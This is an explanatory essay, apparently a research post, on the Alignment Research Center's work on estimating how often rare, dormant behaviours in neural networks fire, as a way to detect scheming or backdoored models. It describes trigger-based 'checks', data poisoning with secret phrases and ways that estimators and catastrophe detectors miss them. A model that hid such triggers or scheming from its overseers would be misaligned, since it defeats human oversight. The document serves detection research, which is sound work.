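When Matolcsi left, ARC planned to let an automated search determine which facts an explanation would cover, rather than draw an explicit line between those that need explaining and those that don't. The search would build the explanation piece by piece while the model trained, using compute equal to some manageable percentage of the model's training compute. A loss function would measure the explanation's quality, so the search would find the easiest and most important pieces first. ARC hoped that by the time the search had used up its compute, the explanation would cover everything that could hide deception. Matolcsi calls the problem of directing the compute to the right things "capacity allocation".

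His example is a model that knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has never connected them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A loss function that rewards better explanations would therefore push the search to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never learned. There is no limit to this kind of extra work, so the search could use far more compute than the model's training did and still not reach the parts that matter for deception.

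Explaining only the model's reasoning, without its knowledge of the world, doesn't help much. The two are probably hard to separate, and sometimes the knowledge matters. For example, investigators who want to estimate how often a model will see a signal to start a coup may need to explain what it expects to encounter after deployment. A model's reasoning, like human psychology, may also have many quirks that the model itself can't explain. Matolcsi concluded that the search would have to be limited to things the model itself knows, but he doubted that this idea makes sense for a tiny network that finds the second-largest number in a list.

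A check that almost never fires is close to the worst case for a search with a limited budget. If the search ranks pieces of the network by how much they contribute to average performance, it would reach the check after almost everything else, if at all.

ARC also considered working backward from catastrophic actions. A slow but trustworthy detector would classify each action as catastrophic or not, and the search would explain only why the detector almost never flags one. The detector could be a weaker, trusted model with a lot of time to think. This would at least direct the budget toward catastrophic behavior, but Matolcsi says ARC had no actual plan for tracing the detector's outputs back to the relevant parts of the model being explained.

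### Copying the priorities of training

One reply to the essay was that ordinary training already solves a very similar problem. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps, memorizes that "Obama" follows "Barack" but compresses many facts about falling fruit into a general idea of gravity. It somehow makes these sensible trade-offs just by lowering the loss, without explicit instructions. The loss function for explanations would then only need to exempt from explanation the facts that training memorizes. Deception is intentional by definition, so it results from the model's reasoning rather than from a memorized fact. A loss function that copied the priorities of training would therefore still require deception to be explained.

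Matolcsi was not persuaded. He was not very surprised that training allocates capacity well, because he sees deep learning as roughly a preference for simple models that fit the data. But that preference doesn't necessarily get rid of scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. He thought an explanation has a harder task than the model, because it must cover the scheming even though scheming neither improves performance nor makes the model simpler to describe. It must also avoid using capacity on the countless other things that are irrelevant to performance. He could not see what would make the search for an explanation include scheming but leave out those other things.

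He is surely right about a check that never fired in training, because nothing would direct a search with the same priorities toward it. The analogy works better for a check that fired often enough to affect the weights.

Another reader suggested avoiding facts about the world by making the question completely formal. One network would turn random numbers into realistic inputs, and another would judge whether the model's response is catastrophic. How often a catastrophe happens would then be a purely mathematical question. Matolcsi replied that this only moves the facts about the world into the weights of the network that generates the inputs, because that network learned from real data. The search could still waste its budget on explaining those facts.

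A member of ARC's staff had hoped that it could make useful progress without dealing with empirical regularities. After discussing this with others, the staff member agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic alignment application could avoid these regularities.

### ARC's answer in 2026

After returning to ARC in 2026, Christiano said that ARC now had a much bolder goal, to explain everything in a purely computational system and to take facts as given only when they describe data from an unknown source. ARC had previously expected to accept even some logical facts without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. He found this scary too, because if the value of a queen needs no explanation, it is hard to insist that the model's honesty does.

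Chess between two programs is purely computational, so ARC should be able to calculate how much less likely a program is to win against a given opponent after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing out many games. If it can't, it can't excuse the failure by calling the result an empirical regularity.

The new plan also separates the explanation from the work of using it. An estimator computes

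estimate of X = G_m(X | π),

where X is the quantity of interest, π is the explanation and m is the amount of compute. If X comes from a random network, there is no structure to point out and π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to learn a single π with roughly a trillion parameters, alongside the network's own training, that helps to answer typical questions about it. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice.

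Christiano thinks this makes capacity allocation unnecessary for the explanation itself. The old plan was to choose what to explain by importance. π instead has to cover all learned structure, and the estimator processes more of the unstructured detail as m grows.

A check that training built would therefore belong in π, no matter how little it affects the loss, but an accidental check might appear there only when m is large enough. ARC aims for its estimates to be at least as accurate as sampling with the same compute. Meeting that goal would not by itself guarantee finding an accidental check with k = 40 until the compute budget covers about 3 trillion runs of the network.

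How much of this will work is very uncertain. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation of a behavior is not much harder than finding the behavior, which he thinks is less than 50–50. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Matolcsi puts that chance at roughly zero. He doubts even the first, more philosophical bet, partly because of the Hadamard conjecture, a claim about square grids of +1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but he and his colleagues could find no simple reason why it should be.

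The clearest evidence so far comes from untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that ARC can predict the average output of wide, simple networks of this kind from their weights, with less compute than sampling needs. These networks had no learned structure to explain, so π could be empty. The result supports the part of the plan that handles unstructured detail, but it does not show whether anyone can learn a useful π for a trained model.

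### Why "always nice" is a complicated fact

ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to take as given, and Christiano's rule is to prefer simple ones. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact, represented by a tiny set of the model's parameters. "The model is always nice" is an equally short sentence, but stating it as a fact about the data requires specifying the inputs on which this particular model is nice, which takes about as much information as describing the model.

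He imagines a world that produces inputs at random, discards any on which the model would misbehave, and draws again. In that world, the model's good behavior would be a fact about the data. But this hypothesis requires a copy of the model inside the process that generates the data, and no reasonable learner would adopt it. The explanation should instead contain a huge number of simple facts, from which the model's good performance follows by calculation.

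Some facts can't be described more simply than by listing them. For example, no description of a randomly chosen function is simpler than a table of its inputs and outputs. Christiano argues that a model capable of scheming is different, because it must do internal work such as planning and inference, and the results of that work are computational facts.

The argument is weaker for a small check than for a whole model. The fact that these forty conditions never hold together is about as complicated as the check itself, which is a single neuron. Picking forty conditions from a million latents takes about 640 bits, which is tiny by the standards of a language model. So a preference for simple facts would not by itself exclude this fact from those an explanation may leave unexplained.

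An explanation can leave out the fact that the check's conditions never hold together. If it includes the check's weights and the fact that each condition holds on half of inputs, independently of the others, it already predicts that the check almost certainly won't fire in a million inputs. Adding the omitted fact would save about a millionth of a bit.

A check with only five conditions might also never fire on a million inputs. If the conditions were independent coin flips, it would have fired about 31,000 times, and never firing would have a surprisal of about 46,000 bits. Something in the data must therefore prevent it from firing. Perhaps two of the conditions never occur together in ordinary text. In that case, "these five never occur together" is a real regularity in the data, and the explanation should include it. This is good because the explanation then contains both the check and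 the assumption that keeps it from firing.

### What counts as mechanistic

The plan depends on keeping two kinds of learning apart. Investigators may learn about the data from samples, but they may not learn about the network that way. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it respects this restriction. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, admits in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody there has a clear definition of the word. The usual rule is the one against extrapolating from observed behavior, applied "for any object". He gives four examples of inferences that break it:

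- A model's loss was low on 100 random inputs, so its average loss is low.
- A neuron in layer 6 and another in layer 8 were correlated on 100 inputs, so they are correlated in general.
- The same two neurons were correlated on 100 samples from a calculated description of the activations in layer 4, so they are correlated in general.
- Someone constructs a ridiculously complicated object from the model by legitimate means and runs it on 100 samples, so the average of those samples is the object's true average.

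The last two examples rule out making the forbidden assumption at a later stage. For the coin-flip check, someone could correctly calculate how the twenty conditions are distributed, draw 100 samples from that distribution, see the neuron stay at zero each time and conclude that it always will. Only that conclusion breaks the rule, and it causes the explanation to miss the check. Cao and colleagues' way of scoring connections would also break the rule, because it assumes that components are unconnected if they were not active together on a dataset.

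Winer also associates mechanistic estimates with a weaker property, which is that they break a big, frightening object into simple pieces that can't work together to deceive. A single neuron is too simple to be deceptive, but someone who examined neurons one at a time would miss deception that depends on how they interact, so the pieces must also be independent. He means subjectively independent, so that learning about one piece wouldn't change anyone's guess about another, just as a smart gambler with limited computing power would see no connection between the next election and the trillionth digit of π.

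### Counting prime factors

Winer illustrates the difference by asking what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Each number has a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if odd. For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has three prime factors and a value of −1. The task is to estimate the average of these values, which is zero if exactly half of the numbers have an even count.

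Both methods can start by checking m numbers and adding up their values. Sampling divides the sum by m, which assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The mechanistic estimate starts from a default of zero and assumes that each number's value is unrelated to the others. Each checked value then changes only its own share of the average, so this method divides the sum by 2³⁰.

Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers, and 520 have an even count and 480 an odd one. The sum is 40.

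| | Sampling | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 40 / 1,000 | 40 / 2³⁰ |
| Estimated average | 0.04 | 0.00000004 |
| Typical error if the values behave like coin flips | 0.03 | 0.00003 |

The mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times as accurate here because chance patterns in a sample don't affect it. Its accuracy comes from two assumptions: that the average of the values tends to zero and that the values are independent. Mathematicians proved the first long ago. Winer wrote that the second was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis implies something weaker than full independence, namely that the sum of the values grows hardly faster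 than it would for coin flips, but this is enough for the estimate to work.

If the assumptions were wrong, the estimate could be very inaccurate. If every number had an even count, sampling would give the correct average of 1 almost immediately, while the mechanistic estimate after 1,000 numbers would be about 0.000001. ARC accepts this error because it expects such a striking pattern to have a reason that someone could supply. Winer adds that investigators may choose at random which numbers to examine, as long as they don't assume the rest are similar.

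Sampling barely changes a mechanistic estimate, which also makes the estimate useful for revealing a dormant check. Suppose investigators know that a check reads forty yes/no conditions but not how it combines them, so their default estimate is that it fires half the time. They try a million different combinations, and the check returns "no" each time. There are about 1.1 trillion combinations, so the mechanistic estimate of the firing rate falls only from 50% to 49.99995%. To improve it, they have to look at the weights. They find forty equal weights and a subtraction of 39, which means the check fires only when all forty conditions are met. The estimate falls to one in a trillion only once the explanation includes the check.

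### Sampling nature but not the model

Investigators can't tell from the weights how often the forty conditions occur in the world, so they have to measure that. Winer allows this because gradient descent has heavily optimized the model's parameters to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, but nothing has optimized nature in this way. He therefore considers it safe to treat nature as a black box.

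Winer's simplest example is an input x that follows a bell curve with a known width but an unknown center. Investigators can estimate the center from samples of x, then calculate the network's average output over that curve. This is more accurate than averaging the network's outputs on the same samples. But they have to assume the shape of the curve in advance, and Winer says some assumption of this sort is probably always necessary. He also says ARC has spent very little time on these problems.

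For the coin-flip check, 10,000 inputs are enough to measure how often each of the forty conditions holds to within about 1% of its true frequency. If the conditions are independent, multiplying the forty frequencies gives the firing rate to within about 6%, whereas direct testing would need trillions of inputs.

The estimate can be far too low if the forty conditions are not independent. Suppose one input in a million comes from an unusual source, perhaps an odd kind of legal document, in which all forty conditions always hold. The true firing rate is then about one in a million, more than a million times the estimate. Yet each condition's frequency rises only from 50% to 50.00005%, a change too small to detect in a sample of 10,000 inputs. To find the source, investigators would have to watch for all forty conditions together, which takes about 3 million inputs and is no faster than watching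 for the check itself to fire.

Christiano acknowledges that ARC still faces a capacity allocation problem when it decides which facts about the data to model. He wants to model roughly the facts that the AI has learned, and thinks that learning everything needed to predict the loss would be enough. ARC would also predict quantities inside the network, which might help. But if the check adds 10 nats of loss whenever it fires, the unusual source changes the average loss by only about a hundred-thousandth of a nat, so an objective based on average loss could easily leave it out. The problem Matolcsi described therefore remains, though it is smaller and now concerns a description of the world.

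Winer makes an exception for data poisoning. An attacker could add documents to the training data in which a secret phrase always precedes harmful code. This pattern is as simple as "Obama" following "Barack", so an explanation could reasonably take it as given. The backdoor would then appear explicitly in the explanation, but someone would still have to notice it in an enormous list of facts about text.

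Some triggers depend on facts that no existing data contain. A good explanation of Hilton's 2032 model would include the comparison with 2032 and the regularity that the text comes from earlier years. Investigators could then change the regularity and recalculate. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes finding failures in chess programs in a similar way, by identifying the assumptions that good play depends on and then violating them.

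The assumption about the year is easy to violate, and everyone knows when it will stop being true. For the model that checks for the prime factors of RSA-2048, the corresponding assumption is that no input contains them. An explanation could state that assumption, but investigators would still need evidence from outside the network to judge how long it will hold.

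## Estimating from the weights how often the check fires

We can try to estimate how often a check fires from its weights and an assumed probability distribution over its inputs. One method, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls layer-by-layer activation modeling, is to use the input distribution to work out a distribution for the first layer's activations, then use that to work out one for the second layer, and so on to the output. The final distribution gives an estimate of the rare output's probability, even if nobody has found an input that causes it.

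Under this approach, omitting the check is a large error because it makes the estimated firing rate zero, which is wrong by 100% however rare the trigger is. By comparison, omitting the check with k = 20 lowers loss recovered by only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. But an estimate can account for the check and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

### A bell curve at every layer

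The simplest version describes each layer's activations as a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. It needs only the average of each activation and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. Multiplying by the weights turns one Gaussian into another, so that step is exact. Replacing negative numbers with zero produces a distribution that isn't Gaussian, so the method approximates it with the Gaussian that has the same averages and covariances.

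For the coin-flip check with k = 20, the sum of the conditions has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.24. The neuron fires if the sum exceeds 19, which is about four standard deviations above the average. A draw from a Gaussian is that high once in 35,000 times, so the estimate is about 30 times the true rate. For k = 40, the estimate is about one in a billion, a thousand times the true rate.

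The Gaussian estimate can also be too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. The odd legal documents from the previous section, in which all forty conditions hold, raise the true rate to about one in a million. But they barely change the averages and covariances, so the estimate stays near one in a billion.

The Gaussian estimate can also be positive for a check that cannot fire. This happens if the third condition is true when exactly one of the first two is true, and false otherwise. The three can then never all be true together, but any two of them still behave like independent coin flips. Every average and covariance is therefore the same as before, and so is the estimate.

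### Multiplying the features

ARC's other version describes the activations as a sum of features, each with a fixed direction and a strength that varies independently of the others. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns each layer's features from the description of the previous layer rather than from sampled activations. It can calculate a bound on its training loss instead of estimating the loss from samples, so in principle it can account for events that no sample would contain.

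ARC imagines a program that flags an action as catastrophic if it is too large in twenty particular directions at once. If a separate feature of the model causes each of these, and each feature is active on one input in a hundred, the estimate is

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

A few thousand samples are enough to measure each feature's frequency roughly. For the coin-flip check, the same multiplication gives exactly the right answer.

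Small errors in the frequencies multiply in such a product. If each of the twenty frequencies is 10% too high, the estimate is 6.7 times too high, and if each is twice what it should be, the estimate is a million times too high. Leaving out one feature makes it a hundred times too high. The assumption that the features are independent matters most. If all twenty always appear together, the true probability is one in a hundred, and the estimate is too low by 38 orders of magnitude.

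### The "lethality" feature

The method also has to find the right features. ARC's version chooses them by minimizing the KL divergence between the activations that the previous layer implies and the new description of them. This divergence is an average over typical activations, so it has much the same weakness as the averages in earlier sections. ARC's example is the "lethality" feature mentioned at the start, which hardly helps to describe normal inputs, so learning it would barely improve the objective.

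If a description gives the coin-flip check with k = 20 the firing rate of the one with k = 40, the rate is wrong by a factor of a million, but the error adds only about 0.000012 nats to the divergence. Getting the frequency of a single ordinary condition wrong by a quarter of a percentage point adds just as much.

The divergence becomes infinite if the description gives zero probability to something that can happen. A well-fitted description will therefore give the trigger some probability, but getting that probability wrong adds very little to the divergence. Lowering the estimated rate by another factor of ten adds about two millionths of a nat.

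ARC wants to replace the KL divergence with a loss that is more sensitive to whatever affects the probability of catastrophe. In 2024 it called defining such a loss one of the major open questions for this approach.

### Computing the same thing twice

Another problem would remain even with the right features. ARC illustrates it with an example from Thomas Read. Let h be a complicated function that returns 1 on half of inputs and looks random to anyone who lacks the resources to analyze it. (This h is unrelated to the triggered behavior called h earlier.) A network's first layer outputs both x and h(x). Its second layer computes h(x) again from x and returns 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the network always returns 1.

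A layer-by-layer description gives a badly wrong estimate. After the first layer, it contains x and a bit that equals 1 half the time. The connection between them is too complicated for the description to capture, so it treats the bit as a coin flip independent of x. When the second layer computes h(x) again, the description treats the result as another coin flip. Two independent coin flips match half the time, so the estimate is 50%.

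Suppose the network does something harmful if the results differ. The estimate implies that this happens on half of inputs, although it never happens. The same mistake can also hide harmful behavior. If the network does something harmful when the results match in all of twenty such comparisons, each with its own function, it does so on every input. But the estimate is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, the same as for a real dormant check with k = 20.

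The remedy is to recognize that both layers do the same calculation and treat h(x) as one random bit that the network uses twice. But a layer-by-layer description doesn't retain how the first layer computed its bit. ARC concluded that an estimator has to model the activations of all layers together.

### Activations that no input produces

This leads to a problem whether or not a description of all the activations includes combinations that no input could produce. ARC credits this dilemma to an example from Eric Neyman.

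If an estimator includes activations that no real input can produce, its estimate will be misleading for a network that checks its own consistency. Such a network might compare two copies of a result, as in Read's example. The comparison always succeeds on real inputs but can fail on these impossible activations, so the estimate includes whatever the network would do after a failure that can't occur.

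A description that includes only possible activations amounts to a distribution over real inputs, so it can give the trigger a positive probability only if it contains an input that triggers the check. ARC considers a family of functions with N possible inputs. Half of the functions always return 0 and the other half return 1 on a single input, and it is computationally hard to tell which kind a given function is. The reasonable estimate of how often a function from this family returns 1 is 1/(2N). With 2⁴⁰ inputs that is 4.5 × 10⁻¹³, half the firing rate of the check with k = 40. But an estimator restricted to possible activations would have to find the triggering input before it could return anything above zero. In practice it would nearly always return zero, when the goal is to estimate the probability without finding the trigger.

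ARC's tentative solution is an estimator that tracks only summary quantities, such as averages and covariances, instead of a full distribution, and calculates the probability from them. These quantities might be inconsistent with each other in a way nobody has noticed, but they would not have to correspond to any particular set of inputs.

### Working backward from a catastrophe detector

So far, the rare output has been easy for a program to recognize. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe, ARC would attach the catastrophe detector from the previous section to the model. The detector labels each action 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not, so ARC would estimate how often the combined network returns 1.

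A detector would also give the search for features a better target. Investigators could start from a label of 1 and work backward, asking what has to happen in each earlier layer. For the coin-flip check, a label of 1 requires the neuron to be above zero, which requires all twenty conditions to hold. Each condition would count as important even if it had no effect on ordinary text. This is easy for one neuron, but Matolcsi reported that ARC had no actual plan for doing it in a real model.

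Nobody has a suitable detector either. ARC proposes a weaker, trusted model that would have more time to think and could question the stronger model about each part of its action, run experiments and flag anything it didn't understand.

The method could still fail in two ways. First, the detector may have no chance of recognizing some catastrophic actions available to the stronger model, in which case the estimate would stay at zero. Even a tiny chance of recognition would help, because an estimator might pick up a one-in-a-trillion probability that testing would miss. Second, the detector may raise false alarms on some harmless actions, just as image classifiers mislabel certain altered images. If this happens more often than a deceptive model slips up, the estimates for honest and deceptive models will look the same.

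ARC argues that the estimates don't have to be very accurate, because catastrophic actions are too complicated to happen by accident. A model that sometimes chooses them deliberately should therefore take them much more often than one that never does. This is plausible, but only if the detector's false alarms are rarer than the deliberate catastrophic actions. *Competing with sampling* lists the detector's fallibility and the difficulty of computing the estimate efficiently as the two hardest problems with the plan.

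Matolcsi doubts that the estimation would work even with a perfect detector. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random words from a dictionary and estimating the probability that it writes at least a hundred words ending with "I want to kill you". A simple program could recognize this ending, but a story could reach it in so many unlikely ways that he thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible. If the model can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds there.

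ARC usually replies that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi tried hard to understand what that meant while he was at ARC, but he still could not explain it. If it refers to a probability that a scheming model explicitly considers while planning, investigators would have to extract that belief from the model, and he doesn't see how describing distributions of activations would help. His example is persuasive for open-ended text, but it poses less of a problem for a check in one neuron, where the rare event has a single cause.

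### Rare words in small language models

The main test of these ideas on language models, Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), used only transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The rare event was that the model's top prediction for the next token was a particular token, chosen at random, such as "tree".

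Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, each with independent tokens. One consisted of hexadecimal characters, one of English words in random order, and one of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. For each distribution they chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimators had a compute budget of about 65,000 model runs, so plain sampling would almost never produce the target. Wu and Hilton established the true probabilities with far more samples.

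The most successful methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. If P is the original distribution and Q the new one, then

firing rate = average of c(x) · P(x)/Q(x) over inputs drawn from Q.

For the coin-flip check with k = 20, Q could make each condition true on 90% of inputs. The check then fires on 12% of inputs, and each firing is weighted by (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or 7.8 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the two gives the correct rate of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. A thousand inputs from Q would normally be enough to estimate this rate to within about 10%.

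The hard part is finding a good Q. One of Wu and Hilton's methods adjusts the probability of each input token separately, favoring tokens that tend to raise the target's logit, the score that determines how likely the model is to output the target. Another takes a random walk through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time and spending more time where the target's logit is high. This method can also find combinations of tokens, such as when the logit is high only if the last two tokens are the same.

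Both methods use gradients, which measure how the logit responds to small changes. Gradients work well for a word like "tree", whose logit varies from input to input, but they would probably not work for the coin-flip check. On a typical input the neuron's sum is −9, and no small change brings it above zero, so the gradient through the neuron is zero and can't be used to identify which conditions to make more common.

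The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives a more extreme case, the cryptographic function SHA-256, which turns any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular output chosen in advance, so importance sampling can't estimate that output's probability. But treating the function as random easily gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

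### Recombining the samples

Wu and Hilton's alternative, activation extrapolation, does not need to find an input that produces the target. Their best version, quadratic logit decomposition, works as follows:

1. Run the model on n inputs and record the activations just before the final step that turns them into logits.
2. Change the coordinates so that the activations vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated.
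3. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates that would make the model output the target, and use its direction.
4. Split each recorded activation into a part along that direction, a, and the remainder, b.
5. Assume that a and b are independent, and combine every a with every b to get n² artificial activations.
6. Calculate the fraction of these that would produce the target.

Sorting the parts avoids testing every pair, so the computation grows only slightly faster than n. With 65,536 samples, there are 4.3 billion pairs.

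An idealized coin-flip check shows why this can help. Suppose a carries ten of the twenty conditions and b carries the other ten. All ten hold in about 64 of the 65,536 recorded values of a, and likewise for b. That gives about 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs that pass the check out of 4.3 billion, or one in 2²⁰, although the check probably never fired in the original samples. If a carried only one condition, b would need to meet the other nineteen, and the chance that any recorded b met all nineteen would be about 12%. ARC accordingly says the method works best when the two parts contribute about equally.

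But the coin-flip check combines its conditions in an earlier layer. By the final layer, the only trace of the check may be a direction that the network uses only when the check fires. If it doesn't fire in any of the n samples, every a and every b is zero in that direction. All n² combinations are then zero there too, so the estimate will be the same as for a network without the check. A Gaussian fitted to the samples has the same problem, because it has no variation in that direction.

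### Importance sampling wins

Both importance sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than a simple Gaussian fit to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The Gaussian fit was barely better than always guessing the best constant. The importance sampling method that changes tokens separately worked best for the smaller models, and the one that uses a random walk worked best for the larger ones. Results varied considerably between input distributions.

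The score was the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the estimate divided by the true probability, the loss is

r − ln r − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and infinite for an estimate of zero, so an explanation that omits the check gets the worst possible score. (Wu and Hilton first passed all estimates through a fitted curve to avoid infinite losses.) It treats high and low estimates very differently. An estimate ten times too high scores 6.7, while one a thousand times too low scores 5.9, which is slightly better. This may be reasonable for comparing estimators, but anyone looking for a dangerous check would want the opposite.

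The larger obstacle is that the score requires the true probability. Wu and Hilton could measure it because their events were no rarer than one in a billion and their models were tiny. For a check with k = 40 in a large model, measuring it would take too much computation, so nobody could tell how good the estimate was.

Matolcsi considers the experiment valuable but calls it a negative result for ARC's methods, which is fair. Hilton himself said that black-box methods, which search for inputs and mostly ignore the model's internals, were ahead at the time. He acknowledged that ARC's method used only the last layer, and hopes later methods will make much more use of the intermediate layers. The comparison may even have favored ARC's method, because Wu and Hilton did not try the most advanced sampling techniques.

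*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling in a more realistic setting, to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular query. It creates an unsafe but otherwise similar version of the model using activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. It then samples answers from the unsafe version and reweights them by how likely the original model was to give them. This takes fewer samples than running the original model repeatedly.

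The rarity there comes from randomness in the model's answers, whereas a dormant check rarely fires because few inputs contain its trigger. If the query lacks the trigger, steering may well bring out the harmful behavior, but the original model would almost never have given those answers, so the estimate is correctly close to zero. The estimate doesn't measure how often a query with the trigger will arrive. The steered model may still be a useful warning that the harmful behavior exists.

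### Matching sampling on random networks

After these experiments, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) went back to simpler networks, guided by a conjecture called the Matching Sampling Principle. In its average-case version, the conjecture is that for every kind of network and every level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. For a trained network, the estimator may also need advice that points out the network's structure. Hilton gives the example of a backdoor, since there may be no efficient way to tell that a network contains one.

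The best results so far are in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain chain of layers like the one described at the start. The paper's method, cumulant propagation, extends the Gaussian approach. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. The three conditions that can never hold together have the same averages and covariances as independent coin flips, but their third-order cumulant is −1/8 instead of zero, so a method that tracks it can distinguish the two cases.

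The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K. Its updates are exact for the step where the network multiplies by its weights, but it uses a sum of polynomials to approximate the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. For networks of width n, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. The algorithm has to correct for cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, or the error does not shrink with width at all.

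At a width of 256, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, they were less efficient than sampling when K reached 4. The paper proves that, for any fixed depth and a strict enough accuracy target, the advantage grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ordinary ones.

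A test on rare events is more relevant here. Cumulant propagation was used to estimate how often a value inside a network with four hidden layers exceeded 3, with about as much compute as 5,695 samples take. With that many samples, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about one in 5,700. Cumulant propagation stayed within 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and it still beat the alternatives down to almost one in 57 million.

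The check with k = 20 fires at a rate within that range, but the method may still be unable to estimate that rate. A rare value in a wide random network comes from many small contributions that happen to point the same way, and their sum is nearly Gaussian. The Gaussian approximation works less well for the coin-flip check, as adding the check's fourth-order cumulant to the Gaussian estimate with the standard formula shows.

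| | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| True firing rate | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Gaussian estimate | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| With the fourth-order cumulant | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | −1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The correction greatly improves the estimate for k = 20, bringing it within a factor of two, but gives a negative probability for k = 40. The cumulants are exact in both cases, so the failure comes from using only a few of them to estimate a probability so far out in the tail.

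### The estimation contest

These algorithms also break down as networks get deeper. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged this in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which invited outsiders to improve on the algorithms. Contestants receive the weights of a random network and have to estimate its average output with limited compute. They may use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms not to use it.

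In the first phase, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organizers then made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. The second phase closed on 17 October 2026.

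*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, helps to explain the result. One team tested ARC's own method with K = 3. The method outperformed sampling by a factor of 46 at a depth of 4, but by only 1.3 at a depth of 32, where it was also unstable. With K = 4 it ran out of memory. The team also found that errors in the estimated averages neither fade nor grow from layer to layer, so they accumulate through the network.

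Another team found that neurons close to their firing thresholds tend to cross them together, and more so in deeper layers. A method that treats each neuron separately can't represent this. That is probably a problem for estimating how often dormant checks fire, because they fire only when several things happen at once.

Some of the better ideas combined the two approaches, using sampling to make the estimate and a calculation from the weights to cancel part of the sampling noise. One such combination cut the error by a factor of 2.4 on new networks. The survey is incomplete because the contestants with the best scores had published nothing about their methods. The contest also scored only estimates of average outputs, which sampling handles best. Sampling is least accurate on rare events, so its success in the first phase does not show that it would win at estimating firing rates.

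### What a random network lacks

A wide random network is unlikely to contain a neuron with twenty equal weights, all other weights near zero, and a threshold just below the sum of the twenty, but training or an attacker can easily produce one. High-order relationships between neurons are usually tiny in random networks, so an estimator can ignore them and lose little accuracy, but a relationship between twenty conditions may be all that matters in a trained check.

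ARC explains the difference with a logic puzzle in which a model behaves catastrophically if its input satisfies 104 clauses. Each clause involves three yes/no variables and rules out one of their eight combinations, so a random input satisfies it with probability 7/8. If the clauses are independent, the model misbehaves with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁴, or about one in a million. This is the correct average over randomly chosen clauses.

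Suppose someone notices that one variable appears in twenty clauses, and that setting it to "yes" satisfies all twenty. On the half of inputs where the variable is "yes", only 84 clauses remain to be satisfied, so the estimate rises to about one in 150,000. If training selected the clauses, there may be many such patterns, and an estimate that treats the clauses as random could be far too low. ARC says that assuming random weights would likewise give a terrible estimate for a trained network.

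ARC hopes to start with the estimate for a random network and revise it during training, as each piece of structure forms. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* suggests splitting the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part, but leaves the details to future work. According to the paper, estimating the output of a trained network, or one built by an adversary, will probably require access to the process that produced it.

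### Lost in the noise

These estimates are ultimately meant to be used in training. Ordinary training can't correct a failure that never appears in the data, but an estimate of its frequency calculated from the weights may still be above zero, and training could then lower it. ARC has tried this on a small scale by training one random network to imitate another without running any samples. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

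For a dormant check, someone would have to supply an input distribution that includes the trigger. Hilton suggests randomizing any details the testers can't get right. If they don't know who will be president in 2032, they can fill in names at random, and do the same for other details that might give the test away. Some document in that distribution may then trigger the check. He adds that the trigger needs a nontrivial probability that "our method is able to spot".

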